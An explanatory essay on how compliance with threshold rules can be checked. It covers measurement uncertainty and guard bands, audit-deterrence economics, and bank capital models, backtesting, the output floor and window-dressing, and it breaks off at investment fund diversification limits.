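# Threshold rules on declared and measured quantities: how compliance can be checked in financial regulation and AI governance

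## Why it matters who produces the number

A threshold rule is one whose legal effect depends on whether a quantity is above or below a stated value. Examples include speed limits, the capital ratios that banks must keep, limits on what an investment fund may hold and, more recently, laws that impose duties once an AI model's developer has used more than a stated amount of computation to train it. To apply any such rule, somebody has to produce a figure to compare with the limit.

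Police could enforce a 100 km/h speed limit with a radar gun, or they could have drivers log their own speed and send in the log every month, with the same fine either way. The driver has no hand in the radar reading, and the police know roughly how far off it can be because they calibrate the gun. With the log, the driver chooses which moments to record, rounds the figures, and can lie. Even an honest driver with a worn speedometer will send in wrong figures, and neither side will notice. To check a log, the police need other evidence, such as time stamps from toll gates, and gathering it costs money that the log was meant to save.

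The log has the advantage of covering the whole journey. The radar measures only a second of it, and drivers who know where the officer stands can brake for that second. So an outside measurement, though harder to falsify, may still miss most of the conduct the rule covers.

### Terms

A cap is a threshold that the regulated party must not exceed, such as a speed limit. A trigger is a threshold that starts a duty, a review or a restriction when crossed. Crossing a trigger does not break the law, but ignoring the resulting requirements may.

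A declared quantity is a value supplied by the party the rule binds. A measured quantity is a value that someone else obtains, or that comes from an instrument the party does not control. A driver's own log of their speed is therefore a declaration, however precise the speedometer. Either kind of quantity can also be an estimate, which is calculated from a model and other data because nobody can count or read the quantity directly. For example, either the police or the driver could estimate a car's speed by dividing the distance between two toll gates by the time the car took to cover it.

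The measurement window is when the quantity is measured, such as at a single instant, on the last day of a quarter, as a daily average, or over a rolling twelve months.

### What to count, and when

Two people can follow the same rule honestly and arrive at different numbers because the rule leaves open what to count. If two people share the driving, for example, a limit could apply to the car or to each driver. For a company, the question is usually which subsidiaries, contracts and activities belong in the total. Measurement cannot settle such questions. The standard reference on checking measurements against limits is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). It is better known as JCGM 106, after the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which drafted it. Its whole method depends on the property being defined clearly enough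 to have "an essentially unique true value". Many regulated quantities fail that condition, or meet it only after pages of instructions on what to include.

The measurement window matters just as much. A driver who spends half an hour at 115 km/h and half an hour at 80 has averaged 97.5, which satisfies a 100 km/h limit on the hourly average but breaks the same limit on speed at any instant. Long averages hide such peaks. If a rule applies only on one known date, the party can arrange its affairs for that date. Short windows also catch crossings that the party did nothing to cause, known as passive breaches, as when market prices change the value of what it already owns.

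### How large the error is

Even when everyone agrees on what to count and when, a reading will contain some error. Suppose the limit is 100 and the errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5. An inspector reads 95. If the inspector knew little about the party beforehand, the true value now has a normal distribution centred on 95 with the same standard deviation. The limit is one standard deviation above 95, so there is about a 16% chance that the party is over the limit, even though the reading is under it.

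The general formula is short. Write T for an upper limit, y for the reading, u for the standard error and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that the true value respects the limit is

Φ((T − y) / u).

For the risk of a breach to fall to 5%, the expression in the brackets must reach 1.64, so the inspector can accept readings only up to 100 − 1.64 × 5, or about 91.8. The gap between the highest acceptable reading and the legal limit of 100 is called a guard band.

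A guard band can also lie beyond the limit. JCGM 106 gives the example of a traffic officer whose radar has a standard error of 2% of the measured speed. To be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h, the officer should write a ticket only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. JCGM 106 calls this guarded rejection, and it calls placing the band inside the limit guarded acceptance. With a limit of 100 and a standard error of 5, the two practices give the following results.

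| Risk of a wrong decision that the inspector tolerates | Accept only readings up to | Penalise only readings from |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.8 | 108.2 |
| 1% | 88.4 | 111.6 |
| 0.1% | 84.5 | 115.5 |

The margin places a burden on someone under either rule. Under guarded acceptance at 5%, a party whose true value is 95, which is within the legal limit, will get a reading above 91.8 and fail about 74% of the time. Metrologists call this a false rejection. The regulated party bears the burden, either by failing or by staying far below a limit it could lawfully approach. Under guarded rejection, the burden moves to the people the rule protects. A party whose true value is 105 will get a reading below 108.2 and pass about 74% of the time, which is a false acceptance.

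The simplest practice is to compare the reading directly with the limit, with no guard band. The OIML guide calls this "shared risk" because both sides bear the risk of a wrong decision, which is as high as 50% for a reading right at the limit. Inspectors who work this way usually also require the instrument to be accurate enough. In one practice from legal metrology, the expanded uncertainty (twice the standard error) may not exceed a third of the permitted error. Only better instruments help both sides at once. For example, halving the standard error to 2.5 raises the 5% acceptance value from 91.8 to 95.9.

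The committee calls the choice of practice a matter of "business or policy decisions", and it amounts to deciding who carries the burden of proof. If a legislature sets a limit of 100 without a decision rule, whoever does the inspecting determines the effective limit, which with the figures above could be anything from 85 to 115. Testing laboratories have dealt with this by writing the rule down. The national members of the standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the committee's text as part of ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement*. UKAS, the British accreditation body for laboratories, reuses the text's examples in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), which has an appendix on the problems that arise when a decision rule ignores uncertainty.

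The committee also works through the example of a factory that tests every resistor it makes and applies a narrow guard band. Of every 100 resistors, 90 meet the specification. The factory ships 83 of these and rejects 7. It also rejects 9 of the 10 bad ones and ships one. The share of bad resistors falls from 10% before testing to about 1% of those shipped, but 44% of the rejects met the specification. A regulator who wants similar assurance about banks or AI developers should expect a similar proportion of unjust refusals, or a larger one. It could be larger because the resistor machine scatters its output around a target in the middle of the permitted range, while people who gain from every extra unit under a cap will settle close to it, where OIML's arithmetic puts most of the wrong decisions.

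Declared numbers raise a further difficulty. The committee explicitly assumes that someone has already corrected the reading for every known systematic effect, so the remaining error is as likely to be high as low. Errors in a driver's log are not like that, because drivers can have a motive to misreport. If they understate their figures by 10, a logged 95 means a true 105, and a guard band of 8.2 does not cover the difference. Widening the band would punish honest drivers and encourage the others to understate by more. Only the prospect of a check can counter the motive to misreport, and checks cost money.

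### What checking costs, and when it works

The usual model of this problem comes from the economist Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). One of two people has an income that varies, and only that person can see it unless someone pays for an audit. The two agree in advance on the payments and on when to audit. Townsend shows that the payment must be the same whenever there is no audit, because otherwise the informed person would always announce the income with the smallest payment. Under his assumptions, the best contract audits only low incomes, when the informed person wants to pay less. Ordinary debt works much like this, in that the borrower pays a fixed amount and the creditors inspect the books only after a default.

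For threshold rules, this result means that a duty based on a figure nobody ever audits places no burden on anyone willing to lie. It also means the authority can accept a party's declaration that it is over a cap, since parties rarely have a reason to lie about that. The audit budget needs to go to declarations that put a party under the cap, especially where exceeding it would have been expensive.

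The authority need not check every declaration. Townsend showed that a random audit can do better than a certain one, because the threat of an audit keeps people honest while avoiding most of the cost. He considered this a serious criticism of the fixed scheme in the rest of his paper, and gave the irregular timing of bank audits as a real example. He assumed that an audit reveals the truth without error.

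Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, start from an authority that examines people with probability p and fines those it catches an amount s. Someone who cares only about the expected result will commit the act if the benefit is at least p × s. Deterring a false declaration therefore requires that the audit probability times the penalty exceed the gain from misreporting. If a firm gains 2 million by going over a cap and declaring a figure below it, and the largest possible fine is 10 million, the chance of an audit must be above 20%. With one audit in fifty, the fine would have to be above 100 million. Since no authority can collect more than an offender owns, deterrence requires a minimum audit rate, whatever fine the law allows.

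Kaplow and Shavell's main result is that an authority can save money by charging people who report their own violations a reduced fine, no larger than the expected fine, which is 2 million in the example. Violators then do at least as well by reporting, the deterrent stays the same, and the authority avoids the cost of examining those who came forward. The saving shrinks if handling the reports and payments is itself expensive. Kaplow and Shavell also list reasons why people do not report in practice. The discount for confessing is often too small, some people underestimate the risk of an audit, and some do not know they have committed a violation. A firm may not know, for instance, that a chemical it uses is on the list of toxic substances. Fines do little to prevent a false declaration of that kind, because the firm believes it is true.

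Audit errors weaken deterrence, most of all near the limit. If an audit clears a guilty party with probability q₀ and condemns an innocent one with probability q₁, Kaplow and Shavell show that the deterrent shrinks from p × s to p × s × (1 − q₀ − q₁), partly because obeying the rule no longer fully protects a party from punishment. In the earlier measurement example, with a limit of 100, a standard error of 5 and no guard band, a firm at 102 passes its audit about 34% of the time, and a firm at 98 fails about as often. The deterrent against moving from 98 to 102 therefore falls to about 31% of its full strength, and the audit rate would have to rise from 20% to about 64% to make up for it. For many caps this does little harm, because a small overrun brings a small gain. It matters more for a trigger that starts an expensive duty, because staying just under the line saves the whole cost of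 the duty, which gives a party a strong reason to make its reported figure come out at 99.

Kaplow and Shavell distinguish these examinations from monitoring, in which an officer at the roadside sees every violation within view. Self-reports from drivers would save almost no enforcement effort, because just as many officers would be needed to deter everyone else. That is why no police force asks for speed logs. Declarations are useful when the quantity is inside a firm's accounts or computers, where regulators can't observe it from outside.

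Tax authorities have the best evidence on how much it helps when a third party already has the number. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a Danish field experiment with over 40,000 income tax filers, a random half of whom were thoroughly audited. Evasion was close to zero for income that third parties also reported, and substantial for income that only the filer reported. The IRS, the American tax authority, also finds that compliance is higher where a third party reports the income, and higher again where the tax is also withheld at source. The IRS puts the net share of wages and salaries misreported in 2014–2016 at 1%, according to *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*, a summary by CRFB, a Washington budget group.

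None of these comparisons assigned types of income at random, and wage earners may differ from business owners in other ways. Auditors also miss some of the income that nobody else has recorded, which suggests that the true gap is wider than the measured one. Still, the pattern fits the deterrence condition well. When an employer has already reported the same figure, a false return is nearly certain to be detected, so even a modest fine is enough to deter lying.

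The same questions apply to any threshold rule, whether it binds a bank, a fund or an AI developer:

- Who produces the number: the regulated party, an outside measurer, or a third party with records of its own?
- What does the number include, and over which window?
- How large is the error, and does it lean in the direction that suits the party reporting?
- Who is able to check the number, and what access do they need?
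- What does a check cost, compared with the penalty and with the gain from a false figure?
- How do parties behave near the line?

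## Bank capital rules that rely on banks' own calculations

A bank funds its loans and investments mostly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which is money from shareholders plus the profits the bank has kept. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it becomes unable to repay its depositors. Regulators therefore require a minimum level of capital. The international standards come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. The Committee cannot make law, so each country decides how and when to adopt its standards.

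The main standard is a minimum for this ratio:

capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, which it calculates by multiplying each asset by a risk weight and adding up the results. A €100 loan with a weight of 50% counts as €50. The ratio must be at least 8%, of which 4.5 points must be common equity, the kind of capital that absorbs losses best, and various buffers are added to that minimum. A bank with €8 billion of capital and €100 billion of corporate loans has a ratio of 8% if the loans have an average weight of 100%, and 16% if the average weight is 50%. Auditors check the capital figure, but the weights are estimates, and at large banks many of them come from the bank's own models.

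Under the Committee's first accord, in 1988, regulators fixed the weights themselves at 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%. Every ordinary corporate loan had a weight of 100%, so a loan to a sound manufacturer needed as much capital as a loan to a firm close to insolvency, and a bank could earn more on the same capital by lending to the riskier one. Banks knew far more about their borrowers than regulators did, and many already had statistical models of the risk. The Committee let them use such models for trading risks from 1996 and for credit risk under Basel II, agreed in 2004, provided that supervisors approved the models. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, note that the Committee set the credit formula so that banks would need less capital if they used models, to encourage them to build models.

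### Testing a trading model against results

A bank's trading desks hold bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives whose prices move every day. The usual estimate of what such a portfolio could lose is its value-at-risk (VaR). A one-day 99% VaR of €10 million means that, according to the model, the portfolio will lose more than €10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. The market then supplies a check that credit lending mostly lacks, because the next day's profit or loss is known by the evening. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996) built a test on this, and the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the chapter of its current standards that covers the test, keeps the main steps:

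1. Each day the bank's model produces a 99% VaR for the next trading day.
2. The bank compares that figure with the next day's result, calculated twice. The actual result includes whatever the traders did during the day. The hypothetical result is what the previous evening's positions would have earned if nobody had traded.
3. A day on which the loss is larger than the VaR is an exception. A day for which the bank cannot produce the figures also counts as one. The bank counts exceptions separately for the two results and reports the higher total.
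4. The total over the last 250 trading days, about a year, places the model in a zone, and the zone sets a multiplier on the capital that the model requires.

The two results correct for each other's weaknesses. Trading during the day can produce losses that the model was not designed to predict. Steady fee income can hide a bad model, so the current rules exclude fees from both results.

Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, with a multiplier of 1.50. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, which older texts call yellow, and the multiplier rises from 1.70 to 1.92. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2.00 and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model. A fifth exception therefore raises the modelled capital requirement by about 13%, and a tenth brings the total increase to a third.

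The boundaries come from a binomial calculation. If the model is accurate, each day has a 1% chance of an exception, and the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 independent days is

C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k).

This gives 8.1% for no exceptions, 20.5% for one, 25.7% for two, 21.5% for three and 13.4% for four. These add up to about 89.2%, so an accurate model has five or more exceptions, and leaves the green zone, about 10.8% of the time. If the model's 99% VaR covers only 98% of days, the bank can expect five exceptions a year, twice as many as with an accurate model. The same formula with 0.02 in place of 0.01 gives a 43.9% chance that this model has four or fewer exceptions and stays in the green zone.

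Moving the line does not solve the problem, as these figures from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* show:

| Reject a model at | Chance of rejecting an accurate model | Chance of accepting a 98% model | Chance of accepting a 97% model | Chance of accepting a 95% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more exceptions | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
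| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

As in ordinary measurement, no single threshold keeps both false rejections and false acceptances low. The Committee gave this as its reason for choosing graded zones instead. In the amber zone, it expects supervisors to ask the bank for more information before they act.

More data would help. With 1,000 trading days and failure set at 15 exceptions, an accurate model would fail about 8% of the time and a 98% model would pass about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and a bank changes its models and portfolio long before then, so most of the evidence would concern a model it no longer used.

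The multipliers penalize banks for exceptions, and the Committee's probabilities show roughly how large the penalty is on average. False alarms raise the capital requirement of a bank with an accurate model by about 1.7%. If trading results follow a normal distribution and another bank's model understates every loss by 12%, its 99% VaR covers about 98% of days. The exceptions raise that bank's multiplier by about 11% on average, so it needs about 4% less capital than the bank with the accurate model. A model that understates losses by 19% covers 97% of days and also saves about 4%. At 29%, coverage is 95% and the saving grows to about 9%, because the multiplier stops rising at ten exceptions. The test therefore removes most of the gain from a low estimate. For a very bad model, the main deterrent is that the bank can lose permission to use it.

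The Committee admits that calculations like this rest on assumptions that often fail. Real trading results have more extreme losses than a normal distribution would predict, which is partly why the Committee set the multipliers higher. The test also ignores the size of an exception, so a loss just above the VaR and a loss ten times as large each count as one exception.

The current standards add tests for each trading desk. A desk loses the right to use the model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. The 99% limit is generous, since by the Committee's figures a desk model that covers only 95% of days would stay within it about 52% of the time. A desk also loses the right if the daily results from the risk model diverge too far from those produced by the desk's own pricing systems. At least 10% of a bank's market-risk capital must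 come from desks that pass these tests, or the whole bank loses the right to use the model.

Backtesting takes supervisors little work because the bank does the daily arithmetic and explains each exception in writing, so the supervisor starts from a single count. The bank has more work, since it runs the comparisons for every desk, and it also bears the burden of false alarms.

### Giving every bank the same portfolio

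Backtesting compares a model with one bank's own results, so it cannot show whether two banks would assign the same risk to the same position. To find out, supervisors asked banks to run their models on hypothetical portfolios. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes the first round, in which 15 banks took part. The Committee's follow-up report of December 2013, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), covers a harder second round. Over two weeks in June 2013, 17 banks in nine countries calculated the risk of dozens of portfolios. Teams of supervisors then visited six of the banks to ask about their choices.

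For the broadest portfolio, which combined all the others except one specialised group of credit products, the banks' models gave capital requirements from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. One bank would therefore have needed about three times as much capital as another for identical holdings. The standard deviation was 26% of the mean. Supervisors had set different multipliers for different banks, which could have explained part of this variation, but the range did not change when the Committee gave every bank the same multiplier.

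Most of the variation came from choices that the rules left to the banks, such as how many years of price history to use. When the Committee removed differences in data period, scaling and percentile method, the variation in VaR fell by about a third. The rest came from differences in how banks had calculated past profits and losses on the portfolios. Banks also disagreed about how far gains in one position would offset losses in another. On the broadest portfolio, some banks cut their stand-alone VaR or stressed VaR by 60% to account for this, and others by 87%.

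The Committee did not say which banks were right, and it had no true value to compare them with. It also warned that test portfolios show how far results could differ, and that variation in real portfolios may be smaller. A wide spread isn't evidence of cheating, because banks making honest but different choices would produce much the same spread.

EU law requires this benchmarking exercise every year for banks that use internal models. One round covered 43 banks from 13 jurisdictions, according to *EBA 2024 reports* (2025), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. The results go to national supervisors, who assess the banks that stand out. The European Banking Authority's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (June 2026) still compares VaR and stressed VaR, because the EU has delayed the newer market-risk standards until 2027.

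This check takes supervisors much more work than counting exceptions, because people have to design the portfolios, track down booking errors and visit banks. It can also change what banks report. Plosser and Santos (2014) warn in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* that a bank that expects a comparison may report what it thinks other banks will report instead of its own view of the risk.

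### When default estimates set the capital

Loans are harder to check. For each corporate borrower, a bank with an approved credit model estimates the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year. The regulators' formula converts that estimate into capital. Before an adjustment for the length of the loan, the capital per euro lent is

K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD],

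where LGD is the share of the loan that the bank loses in a default, R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The first term inside the square brackets is the default rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The formula subtracts the PD because banks are supposed to cover average losses separately.

The risk weight rises steeply with the estimated probability of default (PD) for safe borrowers and more gradually for risky ones. Under Basel II's standard values for a corporate loan, a 45% loss given default and a maturity of two and a half years, cutting the PD from 0.75% to 0.25% lowers the risk weight from 83% to 49%. The same half-point cut from 3% to 2.5% lowers it only from 128% to 122%. A bank therefore gains most from a low estimate for good borrowers, whose defaults are rarest and provide the least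 evidence against it.

Suppose a bank reports a 0.5% probability of default for 200 borrowers when the true probability is 1%. The reported figure implies an average of one default a year, but the true average is two. Even if 0.5% were right, two or more defaults would occur in about 26% of years, assuming independent defaults. In practice, borrowers tend to default together in recessions, so a bank can plausibly blame a bad year on the economy. A credit model also yields only one default rate a year to check, compared with 250 daily results for a trading model.

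Behn and colleagues tested the estimates with data from Germany, which introduced Basel II in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, the 45 that applied to use credit models were the large ones, with about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years, so the same banks estimated PDs both for loans where the estimate set the capital requirement and for loans where it did not because the model was still awaiting approval. The central bank's credit register recorded the estimates and what happened to the borrowers.

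From 2008 to 2012 the average estimated probability of default (PD) was 1.8% for loans under approved models and 2.6% for loans outside them. Yet loans under approved models defaulted more often, at 2.1% to 3.0% a year against 1.9% to 2.6% for the others. For loans outside approved models, where the estimates had no effect on capital, the estimates matched defaults in the first year and were slightly too high afterwards. For loans under approved models, where the estimates did affect capital, they were too low in every year, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point according to the abstract of the paper by Behn and colleagues.

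Banks had started with the portfolios they knew best, so the approved models should have been the better ones. But the two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so the economists looked at firms that borrowed from two banks at once, where only one of the loans was under an approved model. Both banks were estimating the same firm's chance of default, but the estimate was still lower at the bank whose capital requirement depended on it. The gap was widest for borrowers with a low chance of default, where lowering the estimate reduces required capital the most.

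The economists' evidence that banks knew about the extra risk is that interest rates averaged 8.9% on loans under approved models and 7.7% on the rest. They acknowledge that market power could also explain the higher rates, and they had to infer the rates from repayment patterns and company accounts. I find the evidence for systematic bias in the banks' calculations stronger than the evidence for intent.

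In the published version of the study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) conclude that banks "optimized" the rules to lower their capital requirements and systematically underreported risk.

Plosser and Santos found a similar pattern in the United States by comparing banks with one another. American regulators collect data on large loans that several banks share, and since 2009 the biggest banks have had to report their own estimate of the probability of default (PD) for each. The study covers 15 banks and 14,870 loan facilities from 2010 to 2013. Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. The difference in PD between a low-capital and a high-capital bank reached one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets on a typical loan by 33%.

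Banks with little capital might be more optimistic lenders, which would also explain why they have little capital. Plosser and Santos tested this by tracking each bank over time, which removes any fixed difference in attitude, and the pattern remained. It was stronger for large exposures and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The low-capital banks' PDs also explained the interest rates on the loans less well. However, some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period in which the estimates did not yet set their capital requirements, and the median of a few banks' estimates may be wrong.

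Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks' risk estimates for shared loans. They also found wide disagreement, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low. Random disagreement tends to cancel out across a large portfolio, but a consistent bias does not. A supervisor therefore learns more from how far a bank's estimates differ from its peers' on average than from the difference on any one loan.

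Checking the models directly takes a lot of work. According to Behn and colleagues, many banks have more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters. German banks had to use a model internally for three years before it could set capital, and then validate it annually, while supervisors inspected on site. Only very large banks found this worthwhile. They increased their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that stayed with fixed weights, so the compliance cost also gave large banks an advantage over small ones. Plosser and Santos add that American rules set no specific penalty for a model that performs badly, and suggest that Kaplow and Shavell's deterrence condition could help design one.

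### JPMorgan's change of model in 2012

A bank that exceeds a limit on a modelled number can sell positions or, as JPMorgan Chase did, change the model. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had built up a very large position in credit derivatives in London. In January 2012 the position pushed the office over its own VaR limit and, for four days, the whole bank over a limit of $125 million. These limits were internal, so exceeding them broke no regulation, but the bank also published its VaR to investors.

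Management temporarily raised the bank-wide limit, and on 30 January the bank began using a new VaR model. The office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013). The traders did not reduce the position and added to it in the following weeks. In May the bank returned to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The losses eventually passed $6 billion.

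The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that the new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates where the modeller had meant to divide by their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The model still passed the bank's internal review, an example of how an honest mistake can go unnoticed when it benefits the people responsible for finding it. The task force thought that the reviewers may have overlooked the model's flaws because the office was over its limit and wanted approval quickly.

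Backtesting would have been slow to catch this because it needs exceptions to accumulate. It also relies on the bank's own profit and loss figures, which were wrong here too. JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million after concluding that the traders' valuations were unreliable.

### The output floor

In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how far banks' own models can reduce their risk-weighted assets. A bank with approved models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets using the standardised approaches, in which regulators set the weights. The total it uses for its capital ratio cannot be below 72.5% of the standardised figure. For the bank with €8 billion of capital and €100 billion of loans, if the standardised weight is 100% and the bank's models give 50%, the floor raises risk-weighted assets from €50 billion to €72.5 billion and lowers the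 capital ratio from 16% to about 11%.

The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate but does not make the estimate more accurate. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49.0% for loans under approved models and 61.6% for other loans, a ratio of about 80%. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different loans, but a 72.5% floor would probably not have corrected an understatement of that size.

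Once the floor binds, the bank gains nothing from lowering its estimates further. It also loses the reward for safe lending that the models were originally meant to provide. Under the Basel II formula, a loan to a very safe company with a PD of 0.03% has a risk weight of about 14%. If the standardised weight is 100%, the loan's effective risk weight for a bank at the floor is 72.5%, the same as for a loan to a much riskier company without a credit rating.

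*Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, a GlobalCapital opinion piece, objected to an earlier plan to restrict banks' models, arguing that they were not especially elaborate and that letting banks develop them was the core of Basel II. The Basel Committee's 2013 study of trading models gave another reason to keep them. If all banks measured risk in the same way, they might all sell the same assets at the same time, so some variety is useful. Based on their results, Behn and colleagues instead favour simpler rules that are easier to enforce.

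A floor must also be calculated independently of the models it limits. In the Committee's 2013 exercise, one existing floor, for a specialised type of credit portfolio, varied more between banks than the model results it was supposed to limit, because banks calculated it from their own default estimates. The 2017 floor avoids this by using the regulators' weights. It requires every bank with models to maintain two complete calculations and the data for both. Supervisors can compare the two results, but they still have to examine the models of every bank above the floor.

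Countries have adopted the output floor at different speeds. The Basel Committee's timetable reaches 72.5% in January 2028. Australia applied the full 72.5% from January 2023. The European Union began at 50% in 2025, rose to 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030, with some exemptions lasting longer. The United Kingdom starts in January 2027. Canada stopped its increases at 67.5% in 2025, citing uncertainty about when other countries would follow. American regulators proposed in 2023 to end the use of credit models for capital, but began redrafting the plan after strong opposition from banks.

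### Choosing the day of measurement

The leverage ratio divides a bank's Tier 1 capital (common equity plus some similar instruments) by its total exposure, without risk weights. The Basel minimum is 3%. The Basel Committee introduced the ratio after the 2008 crisis as a backstop requirement that banks could not reduce by adjusting their models. But a bank can still cut its exposure for a few days, so its reported ratio depends on the period over which exposure is measured.

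Repo borrowing is the easiest item to cut. In a repo, a bank sells securities and agrees to buy them back shortly afterwards, often the next day. Banks use much of this money to make similar short loans to others, which enlarges the balance sheet while adding little risk. Suppose a bank has €6 billion of Tier 1 capital and €200 billion of exposure, a ratio of exactly 3%. If it cuts its repo borrowing by €20 billion for the last three days of the quarter, it reports 3.33%. If the rule used average daily exposure over a quarter of 63 trading days, the bank would report 3.01%.

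American banks have long calculated leverage from daily averages of their balance sheets, while many European banks reported it as of the last day of the quarter. In *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015), Benjamin Munyan used confidential data on the American tri-party repo market, where a clearing bank stands between borrower and lender. He found that non-American banks withdrew an average of $170 billion at each quarter-end, about 10% of the market and more than twice the market's fall during the 2008 crisis. He attributes the withdrawals to the difference in reporting. They also affected the market for government agency bonds and money market funds, which had to find somewhere else to put their cash.

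The Committee called this window-dressing unacceptable in October 2018. In June 2019 it required banks to disclose the leverage ratio calculated with daily averages for repo and similar transactions, alongside the quarter-end figure. Investors can now compare the two, but the Committee did not base the international minimum on averages. Some national regulators had already gone further.

A related problem affects the list of global systemically important banks, the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. Each receives a score based on its size, complexity and links to other banks, and a higher score places it in a higher band with a larger capital buffer. Buffers in neighboring bands usually differ by half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets. For a bank with €1 trillion of those assets, scoring just below a cutoff instead of just above it would lower the required capital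 by €5 billion. Because the scores use year-end data, a bank near a cutoff has an incentive to reduce its score at year-end.

Finadium, a securities finance consultancy, reported that in 2024 the Committee proposed replacing the year-end figures with averages over the year. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* cites Committee research that attributed around half of the observed year-end contractions to window-dressing by these banks. A supervisor who treated every year-end fall as evasion would therefore often be wrong. Using averages means supervisors do not have to judge banks' motives.

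The Committee considered averages of month-end, quarter-end or daily figures and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. Averaging fewer dates takes less work but makes the result easier to manipulate. A bank could lower a month-end average by shrinking for three days around each month-end, or 36 days a year. To lower a daily average by the same amount, it would have to stay smaller all year, which is what the rule is meant to encourage.

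Daily averages take more work to produce, especially for a group that must combine cross-border claims and derivatives from many subsidiaries. They are also harder to verify. Auditors examine the year-end accounts, but a supervisor checking a figure for an ordinary day has to rely on the bank's internal ledgers. Daily averages may also have a downside for markets. *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price*, on the trade site Risk.net, predicts calmer repo markets at year-end but less room on bank balance sheets, because banks that can no longer shrink for a few days may do less business throughout the year.

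The proposal had not replaced year-end data by October 2025, when the Basel Committee (2025) approved the results of its "end-2024 assessment exercise".

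## Investment fund limits that market prices can breach

An investment fund pools money from many investors to buy shares, bonds and other assets. Most funds for the general public are open-ended, so investors can withdraw on any business day at a price based on the current value of the assets. To protect these investors, the law caps the percentage of a fund that may depend on one company and the percentage that may be in assets that are hard to sell. The manager controls only part of what changes these percentages. While a bank has to do something to look smaller at quarter-end, a fund's percentages move with market prices even if the manager does not trade.

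Suppose a €100 million fund has €9.5 million in one company and may not hold more than 10% of its assets there. If the company's shares rise by 10% while everything else stays flat, the holding is worth €10.45 million in a fund of €100.95 million, or 10.35%, even though the manager has bought nothing. A rise of just under 6% would have reached the cap. Withdrawals can also push the holding over the limit. If prices don't move but investors take out €6 million, and the manager pays them by selling other assets, the holding becomes 9.5/94, or 10.1%.

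Both crossings are passive breaches. To correct the price-driven one, the manager would have to sell about €0.36 million of the shares and keep the cash. That is easy with a large listed company, but harder with a thinly traded bond or when many funds have to sell the same asset at once. In those harder cases, a strict cap would cost investors money for a breach their manager did not cause.

### Testing only when the fund buys

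The US Investment Company Act of 1940 avoids forced sales by testing diversification at the time of purchase. To qualify as diversified, a fund must keep at least 75% of its total assets in cash, government securities, other funds, and holdings that are each no more than 5% of the fund's total assets and no more than 10% of the issuer's voting shares. The other 25% is free of these limits. Under section 5(c) (reproduced by OpenJurist), a fund that met the test when it qualified keeps its status if values later drift away from the requirements, unless a purchase caused or contributed to the discrepancy.

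Even the total in this calculation is fixed between quarter-ends. A 2022 staff report from the SEC, the American securities regulator, explains that "total assets" means the fund's assets at the end of its last fiscal quarter. Compliance staff therefore need to check only the purchases, against a total that changes four times a year.

Under this simple test, concentration can grow without limit. If a fund holds six technology stocks at 4.9% each, or 29.4% in total, and they double in price while the rest stays flat, each becomes about 7.6% of the fund and together they make up 45%, although the law exempts only 25% of assets from the 5% limit. The fund may still call itself diversified, but it can't buy more of the six. The 1940 Act also requires a shareholder vote before a fund gives up its diversified status, so a test that ran continuously could force a fund to choose between selling its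 best performers and calling a vote.

An acquisition test is easy for a fund to apply but harder for an outsider to check. A list of holdings that shows a stock at 7.6% doesn't prove a breach, because price changes alone may have raised the position to that level. An inspector needs the dates and sizes of the purchases and the fund's total assets at the relevant quarter-ends.

### A continuing limit and a duty to correct

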